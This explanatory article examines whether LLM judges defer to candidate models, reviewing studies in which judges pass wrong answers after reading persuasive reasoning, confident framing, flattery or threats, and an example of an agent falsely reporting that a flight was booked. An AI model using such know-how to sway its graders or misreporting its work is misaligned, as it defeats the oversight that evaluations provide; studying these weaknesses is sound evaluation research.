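# Does a stronger AI model defer to the weaker model it grades?

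## What deference by a judge is, and how it differs from other errors

A large language model (LLM) writes answers, computer code or plans in response to a prompt. Developers can pay people to grade these outputs, which is slow and expensive, or they can use a second language model, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". The model that grades is the judge, and the model that produced the output is the candidate. Developers often pick a judge more capable than the candidate because they assume it will catch the candidate's mistakes. That assumption holds only if the judge still relies on its own assessment of the task after reading the candidate's answer.

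The practice of using LLMs as judges took its present form in 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, had six models answer them, and compared the verdicts of LLM judges with about 3,000 votes from 58 expert readers, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes, while two experts agreed with each other on 81%. But the paper also contains an early record of GPT-4 passing wrong answers to problems it could solve.

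Zheng and colleagues give the example of a puzzle in which oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and the question is whether bananas cost more than both. Two assistants answered that this was false, and both argued that the premises contradicted it. GPT-4, acting as judge, called both answers accurate and picked the one with the clearer explanation. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the question without showing it the assistants' answers, it answered "true" and gave the correct two-step reason.

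### How one model grades another

In single-answer grading, the judge receives a question and one answer and returns a score, often from 1 to 10, or a pass or fail. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. The two formats can rank the same answers differently. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet prefer the second when it compares them side by side.

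Either format can include a reference answer, which the judge must treat as the standard. Without one, the judge has to supply the standard itself, and Li and colleagues note that grading suffers in fields where the judge lacks the knowledge. A model can also write the reference answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate session, then added its solution to the grading prompt.

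An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for instance by calling tools or tapping through a phone's menus, and a judge grades it by reading a transcript of those steps. In a typical prompt, *AJ-Bench* (2026) gives the judge the instruction and the agent's full trajectory, asks it to look for errors and inconsistencies, and has it finish with "true" or "false". How much the judge sees varies. Among the six methods in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), one shows the judge every screenshot with the agent's taps marked on it, and another shows only the last screen and a structural description of it. A judge that sees only the last screen is exposed to much less of the candidate's own account, which could sway its grade.

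Here, the stronger model is the one that solves more of the tasks in question when it works alone, whatever its general reputation. The gap between two models can differ greatly from one subject to the next. On the 80 questions of Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 won 76.6% of its comparisons with other models on science and engineering knowledge, while GPT-3.5 won 52.8%. In coding, they won 56.3% and 55.0%. Win rates are only a proxy for tasks solved, but they show that a judge with a large overall lead may have almost no lead on the material it grades.

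### Framing, tone and interpretation

A judge can adopt several parts of a candidate's output besides its final answer. One is its framing, meaning the premises and the description of the situation that the output takes for granted. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends its work with "Your flight has been booked", but the real outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A judge that goes on to assess how politely the agent handled the booking has accepted that a booking exists.

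Tone is the way an output expresses a claim, apart from the claim itself. "The total is $295" and "I may have slipped somewhere, sorry, but I get $295" make the same claim in different tones, so a judge checking whether the sum is right should give both the same verdict.

Interpretation means which reading of an ambiguous task an output follows. Anthropic describes a coding task that asks for a script without specifying where to save it, although the tests look in one particular place. If a candidate saves the script elsewhere, a judge may adopt that reading of the task simply because it is the first one the judge saw. This is less clearly a mistake, since the task allows both readings. Deferring to the candidate's interpretation is a clear error only where the instructions or their purpose rule it out.

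### Three reasons for a changed verdict

A judge defers when it would have graded a candidate's work correctly, but the way the candidate presents that work changes the verdict. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) uses a similar comparison to measure a judge's bias, altering a response in some respect, such as its length, and checking whether the verdict stays the same. Deference also requires that the verdict was right before the alteration. The change can go in either direction, so a judge that fails a correct answer because the candidate sounded unsure has deferred too.

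A changed verdict alone is weak evidence of deference, because a judge may change its verdict for other reasons after reading a candidate's reasoning chain (the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer). In another problem from Zheng and colleagues, the task is to count the integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The correct answer is 19, but a candidate argues carefully for 20.

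- *Inability.* A judge that cannot solve the inequality has nothing to set against the argument. It passes the answer 20, but it would have been guessing anyway.
- *Learning.* Suppose that a judge had itself counted 20, and that a different candidate's reasoning shows why the answer is 19. The judge changes its verdict and is now right. This is what anyone would want from a grader that reads the working.
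- *Deference.* A judge that reaches 19 when it works alone reads the argument for 20 and passes it.

GPT-4 did the last of these. When Zheng and colleagues asked it the problem separately, it answered 19, but as a judge it endorsed the candidate's answer of 20. Although the judging prompt told it to solve the problem independently before comparing, its solution repeated the candidate's text, including the arithmetic error.

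It is harder to say how often this happened, because the test by Zheng and colleagues covered only ten mathematics questions and one judge, GPT-4 from early 2023. GPT-4 judged the two answers to each question in both orders, which makes 20 judgments. With the default prompt, it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of them. That number fell to 6 when the prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had written separately. The 14 errors include both inability and deference. The fall to 3 suggests that inability explains few of them, because GPT-4 had worked out everything in the reference solution by itself.

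Leniency also differs from deference. In two cases that *RealMath-Eval* (2026) analyses, an LLM judge identifies the key mistake in a student's solution but still awards too many points. Its assessment of the mathematics does not change, but it applies a more lenient marking scheme than the human experts did. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, is another separate error.

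### Error rates, sensitivity and threshold

A judge that passes or fails outputs can go wrong in two ways. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that it passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it fails. Each rate has its own denominator, which a single agreement figure hides. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, compares an LLM judge's verdicts on answers by GPT-4o with those of human raters:

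| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the humans agree on 88.3% of answers. The humans accepted 72.0% of the answers, and the judge rejected 15% of those (10.8 / 72.0). It accepted about 3% of the answers the humans rejected (0.9 / 28.0). This judge is strict, and some of the answers it failed were accurate but not specific enough.

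Raw agreement also depends on the mix of outputs, even if the judge stays the same. With the same error rates, the legal judge would agree with the humans 86% of the time on a set where 90% of the answers are correct, and 96% of the time on a set where only 10% are correct. A judge that passed every answer unread would agree with the humans 90% of the time on the first set, as would one that failed every answer unread on the second. Many users of LLM judges ignore this problem. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or adjust them with rules of thumb.

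The two error rates are better, but one of them alone can still mislead. A judge can lower its false rejection rate by learning to recognise correct work, or merely by passing more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human perception, separates these possibilities with two quantities:

d' = z(share of correct outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

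c = −½ × [z(share of correct outputs accepted) + z(share of wrong outputs accepted)]

The function z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', is zero for a judge that accepts wrong outputs as often as correct ones, and it grows as the judge gets better at telling them apart. The threshold, c, is zero for a judge that favors neither accepting nor rejecting, positive for a strict judge and negative for a lenient one. For the legal judge, d' is about 2.9 and c is about 0.4.

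*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) shows why the separation matters. Three open-weight models checked mathematical solutions that humans had already labelled. In one condition, the model's context also included a finished exchange in which it had checked and repaired a different solution. With that exchange present, Ministral-3-14B's false rejection rate (the paper's "false-alarm rate") fell from about 69% to 63%, and its false acceptance rate rose from 3.1% to 4.3%. By the formulas above, d' barely moved, from 1.37 to 1.40, while c dropped from 1.18 to 1.02. The model became more lenient with little sign of getting better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, which the false rejection rate alone would not reveal.

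Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested three models with five wordings of the instruction. The threshold moved toward leniency in all 15 combinations, and 13 of those shifts remained significant after correction for multiple testing. No change in d' remained significant, although their test for d' was only half as sensitive. The leniency did no harm here because the model had been far too strict. Of 50 false alarms they checked by hand, 41 were simply wrong.

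A setting can also change sensitivity and threshold together. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran three models through 168,000 trials of factual discrimination and found that raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed both.

Deference can lower either c or d'. If a confident tone makes a judge pass more outputs, correct and incorrect alike, c falls and d' may not change. If the judge adopts the candidate's reasoning and so can no longer tell a sound argument from a faulty one, d' falls. A stricter instruction can correct a loose threshold, but it cannot restore the judge's ability to tell the arguments apart.

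### Two opposing expectations

A stronger judge could plausibly see through a weaker model's errors, because it can work out the answer itself and because stronger judges have been harder to fool in some simple tests. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of their own list items. The padding fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a similar trend across eight newer judges. Swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of verdicts by the small Qwen3-1.7B but only 12 to 15% of those by the more accurate MiniMax models. That is a correlation on one dataset, and even the best of these judges changed more than a tenth of its verdicts when the answers themselves were the same.

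The opposite expectation comes from how a language model produces a verdict. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes the process as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where the evaluation E is text that the model generates piece by piece from the work under review, x, combined with the surrounding prompt, C. The judge therefore generates its verdict partly from the candidate's words. On this view, any text in the context influences what comes after it, so being able to solve a problem alone only partly protects the judge, and one would expect GPT-4 to copy the solution to the inequality, as it did.

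Newer models are not clearly better at ignoring irrelevant cues. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve bias tests, each of which adds or changes a cue that should not affect the verdict. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 14.0 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would produce, and GPT-4o changed 8.7. The median for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5, was 9.7. Not all of these changes are deference. On one cue, the typical 2026 judge moved 68 percentage points away from the response that carried it, so it seems to have penalized the cue rather than trusted it.

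Both expectations could be true of the same judge, because greater strength could help it resist some cues but not others. Each experiment tests only one part of the question. Some add the candidate's reasoning, some change only the tone, and others place a false note beside the work. The experiments also use different judges and tasks, so a result for one kind of influence can't be assumed to hold for the others.

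## Showing the judge the reasoning behind an answer

Many models now write a reasoning chain before they answer, so anyone who grades their answers has to decide whether the judge should see it. The chain might help the judge find a mistake, but if the answer is wrong, it might also give the judge an argument for it that the judge would not have thought of. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* by having judges grade the same answers twice, once without the chain and once with it.

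Tu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). Qwen3 models in three sizes (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered them. Ten models judged the answers, but only six of them judged the MATH-500 answers and the answers by DeepSeek-V3.1. Tu and colleagues class GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong judges because of their size and how well they answer such questions. They class the other seven, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4 families, as weak.

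The prompt told the judge to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if it was not, so a rejection may mean only that the judge had doubts. To save computation, Tu and colleagues did not let the judges reason before giving this one-word reply, so the verdicts are closer to first impressions than to careful checks.

### Weak judges became lenient and strong ones strict

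On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% correctly. When the same model judged those answers without the reasoning, it passed wrong answers on 38.2% of all items, and with the reasoning the share rose to 65.8%. The other six weak judges also passed more wrong answers when shown the reasoning, while the strong judges passed fewer. The share fell from 34.6% to 18.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1, from 22.0% to 5.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only from 23.4% to 22.0% for GPT-4o.

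One of the questions is who the girl is in Green Day's "21 Guns" video. The correct answer is Lisa Stelly. Qwen3-8B's reasoning first places the song on the wrong album, then names Amanda Kessel, described as a fan with a connection to the band. It then includes a reminder to make sure and confirms the name. The rest of the reasoning is consistent with the initial error. Tu and colleagues think this kind of internal consistency misleads weak judges.

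A chain can also contain evidence against its own conclusion. When asked what year Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B answers 1958, but its reasoning includes a note that some sources date the first import to 1957. The correct answer is 1957, so a judge that reads the reasoning closely has a reason to doubt 1958 that it would not have from the answer alone.

The paper also tracks which verdicts changed. When the Qwen3-8B judge saw the answer alone, it correctly rejected a wrong answer on only 38.6% of all items. When it saw the reasoning, it reversed nearly nine in ten of those rejections, or 34.0% of all items. Claude switched from rejecting a wrong answer to accepting it on 0.6% of items, and from accepting one to rejecting it on 16.6%.

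Qwen3-8B's reversals fit the definition of deference, since the judge correctly rejected the answer alone, then accepted it after reading the candidate's argument for it. Some of its correct rejections were probably luck, because it had accepted half of the wrong answers. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.6, so a few verdicts would have changed on a second run with no new text, but randomness alone would not produce changes so heavily in one direction.

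### Stricter judges were not more discerning

Two of the three strong judges agreed with the answer key more often when they saw the reasoning. Claude's agreement rose from 75.8% to 84.0% and DeepSeek's from 63.4% to 76.2%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 74.0%. Tu and colleagues take this as a sign that strong models can use the reasoning as evidence. But 76.8% of these answers were wrong, so a judge that failed every answer without reading it would have agreed with the key slightly more often than DeepSeek did with the reasoning.

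The paper reports two kinds of error, "overconfidence" (wrong answers passed) and "conservativeness" (correct answers failed), both as shares of all items. Dividing overconfidence by the share of wrong answers (76.8%) gives the false acceptance rate, and dividing conservativeness by the share of correct answers (23.2%) gives the false rejection rate. The rates below, and the values of d' and c, were calculated from the published percentages and do not appear in the paper.

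Take Claude. Of the 500 answers, 384 were wrong and 116 were correct. Without the reasoning, Claude passed 110 of the wrong answers (28.6%) and failed 11 of the correct ones (9.5%). With the reasoning, it passed 29 of the wrong answers (7.6%) and failed 51 of the correct ones (44.0%). With these rates, Claude's sensitivity, d', comes to:

Without reasoning: d' = z(0.905) − z(0.286) = 1.312 + 0.564 ≈ 1.88

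With reasoning: d' = z(0.560) − z(0.076) = 0.152 + 1.437 ≈ 1.59

The same calculation for four of the judges gives:

| Judge | Reasoning shown | False acceptance | False rejection | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 50% | 16% | 1.02 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 86% | 4% | 0.65 | −1.39 |
| GPT-4o | No | 30% | 11% | 1.73 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 29% | 17% | 1.51 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 45% | 9% | 1.49 | −0.62 |
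| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 23% | 25% | 1.40 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 29% | 9% | 1.88 | −0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 8% | 44% | 1.59 | 0.64 |

Claude and DeepSeek caught more wrong answers because they marked more answers wrong overall, including correct ones. If half of the answers had been correct, Claude's agreement with the answer key would have fallen from about 81% to 74%. Qwen3-8B became more lenient, and it also got worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

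With only 116 correct answers, each d' in the table has a standard error of around 0.2, so the fall for any one judge could be chance. All ten judges had a lower d', but they graded the same 500 answers, so this is weaker evidence than ten separate experiments would be. The shifts in c for Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek and Claude are several times larger than their standard errors.

Seeing the reasoning raised Claude's false rejection rate on Qwen3-8B's answers from 9% to 44%, but a jump that large may be unusual. With Qwen3-32B, Claude failed 71% of correct answers when it saw the answers alone, and seeing the reasoning raised that only to 79%. Tu and colleagues do not explain why the answers-only rates for the two models differ.

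The other two strong judges show a similar pattern on HotpotQA. By the same recalculation, GPT-4o's false acceptance rate fell from 21% to 16%, while its false rejection rate rose from 21% to 38%. DeepSeek's false acceptance rate fell from 16% to 7%, but its false rejection rate rose from 38% to 68%.

Whether those rejections are mistakes depends on what the judge is supposed to grade. The prompt asks only whether the answer is correct. Tu and colleagues point out that developers usually train reasoning models on whether the final answer is right, so a model can reach a correct answer through faulty steps. A judge that rejects such an answer has made an error under this prompt, though someone who wanted to grade the reasoning might want that rejection.

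### Mathematics, where the judge can check the steps

A judge that has no information about Lisa Stelly can't come up with her name by reading more carefully. One might expect the reasoning to be more useful in mathematics, where the judge can check the steps.

On GSM8K, showing the Qwen3-8B judge the reasoning behind each answer raised its agreement with the answer key from 75.2% to 94.6%. But 94% of the answers were correct, so a judge that passed every answer would have agreed with the key 94% of the time. With the reasoning, the judge passed 99% of all answers, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12 without it. It also almost entirely stopped failing correct answers, which may be a real gain, but 30 wrong answers are too few to show whether it got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

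A balanced subset of MATH-500 gives a fairer test, because a judge can't score well on it by passing or failing everything. Tu and colleagues paired 70 correct answers by Qwen3-8B with 70 wrong ones. Qwen3-14B passed 24 of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 61 with it. Without the reasoning, GPT-4o passed one wrong answer and failed five correct ones. With the reasoning, it passed six wrong answers and failed eight correct ones. The numbers are small, but the reasoning didn't help GPT-4o, which already judged well without it.

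Seeing the reasoning can help a weak judge. It helped Llama-3.1-8B, even though it harmed the Qwen3 judges on the same problems. With the reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B failed 2 correct answers instead of 14 and passed 49 wrong answers instead of 52.

### Reasoning from a stronger candidate

Even the strong judges were swayed by reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1. In an appendix, Tu and colleagues report that this reasoning raised the pass rate of all six judges they tested, on both Natural Questions and GSM8K. On GSM8K, most of the added passes were right because 95.6% of DeepSeek's answers were correct. On Natural Questions, only 46.4% of its answers were correct, yet GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 52.8% to 91.6%.

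GPT-4o judged all four candidates on Natural Questions, so it gives the clearest view of how the effect changes with the candidate. The false acceptance rates are again recalculated:

| Candidate | Answers correct | GPT-4o's false acceptance, answer only | GPT-4o's false acceptance, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.2% | 30% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.2% | 29% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 32% | 38% |
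| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.4% | 17% | 87% |

GPT-4o was better at rejecting DeepSeek's wrong answers than those of any other model until it saw the reasoning behind them, when its d' fell from 2.5 to 0.7. This rules out the explanation that DeepSeek's wrong answers were inherently harder to recognise, a separate problem with strong candidates that the next section covers.

The reasoning swayed Claude less, but Claude's false acceptance rate still rose from 12% to 63%. Its false rejection rate also rose, from 8% to 22%, so the reasoning made it worse at judging both correct and wrong answers. Its d' fell from 2.6 to 0.4. Unlike the small changes with Qwen3-8B's answers, these changes are far too large to attribute to sampling error.

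Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong. They did not test this, and the sudden jump between Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek could also come from another difference in how the two models write. The paper also puts DeepSeek in the same class as GPT-4o and Claude, so this is not a clean case of a stronger judge deferring to a weaker candidate. For a developer, the gap in strength between judge and candidate may matter more than the judge's own strength.

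A preference for familiar text can't be the main cause, because GPT-4o and Claude were reading another model's reasoning. Tu and colleagues also had Qwen3 models answer a question and then immediately judge their own answer. Qwen3-8B passed 61.4% of its answers this way and 61.7% when it judged its own answers and reasoning as an outside judge, so presenting the work as its own made almost no difference.

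### Fluency, facts and position

To find out what in a reasoning chain affects the verdict, Tu and colleagues inserted sentences unrelated to the question before or after the candidate's reasoning. Four statements of common knowledge, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, interrupted the flow of the chain without adding a false claim. In other versions, they made some of the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100.

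The test again used Natural Questions and answers by Qwen3-8B, but 44.8% of the answers were correct this time, against 23.2% in the main comparison, so the pass rates are comparable only with each other:

| Judge | Answer only | With original reasoning | True sentences at the start | True sentences at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% |
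| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Putting a few irrelevant facts at the start of the chain of reasoning eliminated the whole increase that the reasoning had produced in Qwen3-8B. The argument for the answer was unchanged, so Qwen3-8B had been responding to more than the argument's content. The same facts had much less effect at the end of the chain. Tu and colleagues compare this to a human reader, who may distrust a whole argument after an odd beginning but forgive an odd ending.

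The strong judges were even more sensitive to presentation, which made them too strict in this test. When the facts came first, DeepSeek passed at most five of 500 answers, although 224 were correct, so it failed at least 219 correct answers. Sentences about the Earth's orbit and the number of bones in the human body may be a fair reason to suspect that a candidate is confused, but they do not bear on whether its answer is correct.

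False sentences usually lowered the pass rate further, but adding more of them did not reliably lower it more. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 18.4% with true sentences at the start to 7.8% in the third of four versions meant to be increasingly false, then rose to 23.4% in the last. One possible reason is that the last version contains fewer errors than the third. In the prompts printed in the paper, the last version is labelled as entirely wrong but correctly calls the Pacific the largest ocean, while the third calls it the smallest.

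The test also reports only pass rates for correct and wrong answers combined, so it can't show whether breaking up the reasoning changed how well the judges told the two apart or only how readily they passed answers.

Earlier work had suggested that judges rely on the form of an answer. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found that simple linguistic features, such as sequences of parts of speech, could predict 70% of judges' decisions on mathematical answers. This doesn't prove that the judges used those features, since better models may write differently. The inserted sentences are stronger evidence because they change the text but not the answer.

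### Newer judges, and questions they can answer

Tu and colleagues never checked whether a judge could answer each question by itself, but Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They gave 14 judges questions about images, with answers and explanations by GPT-5.4 mini, and changed the explanations while keeping the answers fixed.

The main set has 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. An ordinary justification of 80 to 100 words raised the average false acceptance rate from 57.6% to 70.3%, and the candidate's own reasoning chain raised it to 71.4%. The average false rejection rate fell from 23.3% to 12.6% with the justification and 11.7% with the reasoning chain. These judges became more lenient on average, as their threshold for accepting an answer, c, dropped by 0.39 with the justification and 0.45 with the reasoning chain.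 Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, d', showed no clear change.

Seeing the candidate's reasoning affected stronger judges less, but it still affected most of them. Gemini 3 Flash was clearly stronger than GPT-5.4 mini, answering 73.9% of the questions correctly on its own, compared with 52.2%. The candidate's reasoning still raised Gemini 3 Flash's false acceptance rate from 59% to 70%. The rate rose from 65% to 73% for GPT-5.4 and fell slightly, from 39% to 37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

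Cai and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly by themselves, so inability explains little of their grading errors. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when given no explanation and 77% when given a persuasive one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had answered every question correctly, yet persuasive explanations lowered its rejection rate by 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not become more lenient. The effect was smaller than on the harder questions, but it is much better evidence of deference.

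An explanation made the judges more lenient only if it supported the particular answer. Vague text about "key visual elements" made them very slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made all 14 judges much stricter. Irrelevant facts had a similar effect in the experiment by Tu and colleagues. Cai and colleagues tried 41 openly persuasive techniques, including flattery and threats, but these worked no better than a plain justification. The techniques lowered the rejection of wrong answers by an average of 12.5 points, compared with 12.7 for the plain justification.

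Cai and colleagues also had six open-weight judges reason before giving a verdict. A plain justification still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14.1 when they answered at once. The closed models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the test doesn't show how much reasoning would protect the strongest judges.

More detail can make a judge stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The judges were also given increasingly detailed, template-written accounts of how an assistant had verified its choice. They caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail, even when the account included a false claim that the assistant had checked the requirement the restaurant failed. But they rejected 60% of the good recommendations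 with the most detailed account, compared with 39% with none. The increase was large in three open-weight models and small in two Claude Opus models.

In this experiment, the judge could always see the review that exposed a bad recommendation, whereas the judges of Natural Questions had to rely on memory. An account of the candidate's checks can't easily hide a mistake when the judge can see the evidence against it, but it does give the judge more claims to confirm. Many of the false rejections happened because the judge couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Chen and colleagues fixed this by labelling the reviews. False rejections then fell sharply, but in the three open-weight models they still rose as the account became more detailed, from 5% to 30% for Gemma 3 27B.

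## Fifteen models grading one another

Reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1 swayed GPT-4o far more than reasoning from the weaker Qwen3 models did, but Tu and colleagues compared only four candidates. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade one another's answers, which shows how much the strength of the grader and the strength of the graded model matter. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

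The models answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language, such as whether a conclusion follows from a short passage. The judge saw the question and the candidate's whole response, including its steps, but no reference answer. It wrote out its own reasoning before giving a verdict, unlike the judges in Tu and colleagues' study.

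### Comparing candidates on the same problems

Each model tried each problem 64 times. Its share of correct attempts measured its strength, and the average share across all the models measured how easy the problem was.

A strong model gets fewer problems wrong, and those tend to be the hard ones, so judges could miss more of its mistakes just because the problems are harder. To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues measured error detection only on problems that each of the 15 models had got wrong at least once. They picked one wrong answer per problem from each model at random, repeated this eight times and averaged the results. For correct answers, they used problems that every model had solved at least once.

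Every candidate is therefore compared on the same problems, but the comparison still relies on the answer key. If the key is wrong, a strong model's correct answer counts as an error, and a judge that accepts it appears to have made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues rechecked answers that their automatic checker had marked wrong, which catches correct answers in an unusual format but not mistakes in the key.

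### Wrong answers by weaker models are easier to reject

Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong mathematics answers but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Nearly all the judges accepted a larger share of wrong answers in all three subjects as the candidates got stronger.

The judges also accepted more correct answers from stronger candidates, though the increase was much smaller. Part of the effect may therefore be a lower threshold for accepting their answers. Suppose, using invented figures, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 84% of Llama's correct answers and 99% of Qwen3-32B's. Its sensitivity, d', would be almost the same for both, about 1.5 for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen3-32B, even though its actual false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83%. The real d' can't be calculated properly because the correct and wrong answers come from different sets of problems.

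Of the two candidates, only Llama-3.1-8B is weaker than the judge, Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen3-32B is better than the judge at hard mathematics. On one group of hard problems, it got about 60% right and the judge got about 40%. The 17% therefore comes from a judge grading a model that outperforms it.

Even with Llama, the judge passed about a third of the wrong answers. The published results do not show how many of those problems Qwen2.5-72B would have solved alone. Zhou and colleagues had its 64 attempts at each problem, but they compare solving with judging only in averages over groups of problems. They also never had the judge grade a final answer without the steps, so its verdicts with and without them can't be compared. The judge may have passed the wrong answers because of inability, deference or both.

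A stronger judge can still greatly improve a weak model's results. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B's accuracy was 10.3 percentage points lower than Gemma2-27B's. When Zhou and colleagues discarded every answer that GPT-4o rejected, the gap among the remaining answers shrank to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes.

### Coherent mistakes and shared mistakes

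Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of mistakes models make. A weak model often contradicts itself or gets basic arithmetic wrong, which a judge can notice without solving the problem. A strong model is more likely to make one mistake early and reason consistently from it.

In their example, two people each choose one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the two primes have an even sum. The sum is even if both choose 2 or both choose an odd prime, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then included the odd sums in its total and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B, as judge, spotted the contradiction and worked out 13/18.

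GPT-4o answered the same question with 25/36. It overlooked the case in which both people choose 2, and the rest of its solution followed from that mistake. Qwen2.5-72B marked this answer correct and repeated GPT-4o's claim that both numbers must be odd.

Qwen2.5-72B may have deferred in this example, or it may have been unable to solve the problem without help. It did reach the right answer when it graded Llama, but Llama's response contained the correct list of cases, and the judge may have needed that list.

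To test their explanation more widely, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors and missing final answers. These flaws were rarer in stronger candidates' answers, which fits the explanation. However, GPT-4.1-mini, like the judges, is a language model reading the candidate's text, so it might also miss a contradiction in a well-written solution. The analysis also relates these flaws to the candidate's strength, not to whether a judge passed the particular answer.

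A judge may also miss a mistake because it would have made the same one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. In a subset of 12 models, judges passed more wrong answers by candidates whose solutions resembled their own, even when the two models came from different families. Models that were better at solving problems also passed more wrong answers from their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

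Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so their similarity could explain part of the 17% figure. If the judge, working alone, makes the same mistake as the candidate, the cause is inability rather than deference. Lu and colleagues report correlations, which don't show how much of the effect comes from shared mistakes and how much from coherent writing.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a design that separates some of these causes. Six models answered questions about medical images, and every judge graded the same set of their wrong answers without being told which model had written each one. A statistical model then adjusted for how lenient each judge was overall and how easy each candidate's mistakes were to miss. After both adjustments, judges were still more likely to pass a wrong answer if it was their own.

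### Where a stronger judge helps

Zhou and colleagues scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected. A judge that guesses gets 50%. Over all problems, better solvers were better judges, but how much solving ability helped depended on how hard the problems were.

On hard problems, being better at solving them made little difference to how well a model graded the answers. On mathematics problems that the models got right 20 to 30% of the time on average, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both graded with a balanced accuracy of around 70%. Zhou and colleagues think that even the best models were not good enough at these problems for their extra ability to improve their grading.

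On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose steadily, but not steeply, with the share of problems a model could solve. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of the mathematics problems in this group and judged with about 75% accuracy, while another model solved about 50% and judged with about 70% accuracy.

On easy problems, judging improved steadily as the share of problems the judge could solve rose to about 90%. Above that, small gains in solving came with large gains in judging. In the easiest group, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost everything, but their judging accuracy differed by about ten points. A judge that can solve nearly every problem may still miss a mistake in another model's solution. Missed mistakes may not explain the whole difference, because balanced accuracy also counts correct answers that the judge rejects.

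Replacing a weak judge with a strong one also helped less when the candidate was strong. In ordinary-language reasoning, GPT-4o rejected fewer of the strongest candidate's wrong answers than Qwen2.5-7B did, and both rejected fewer than half.

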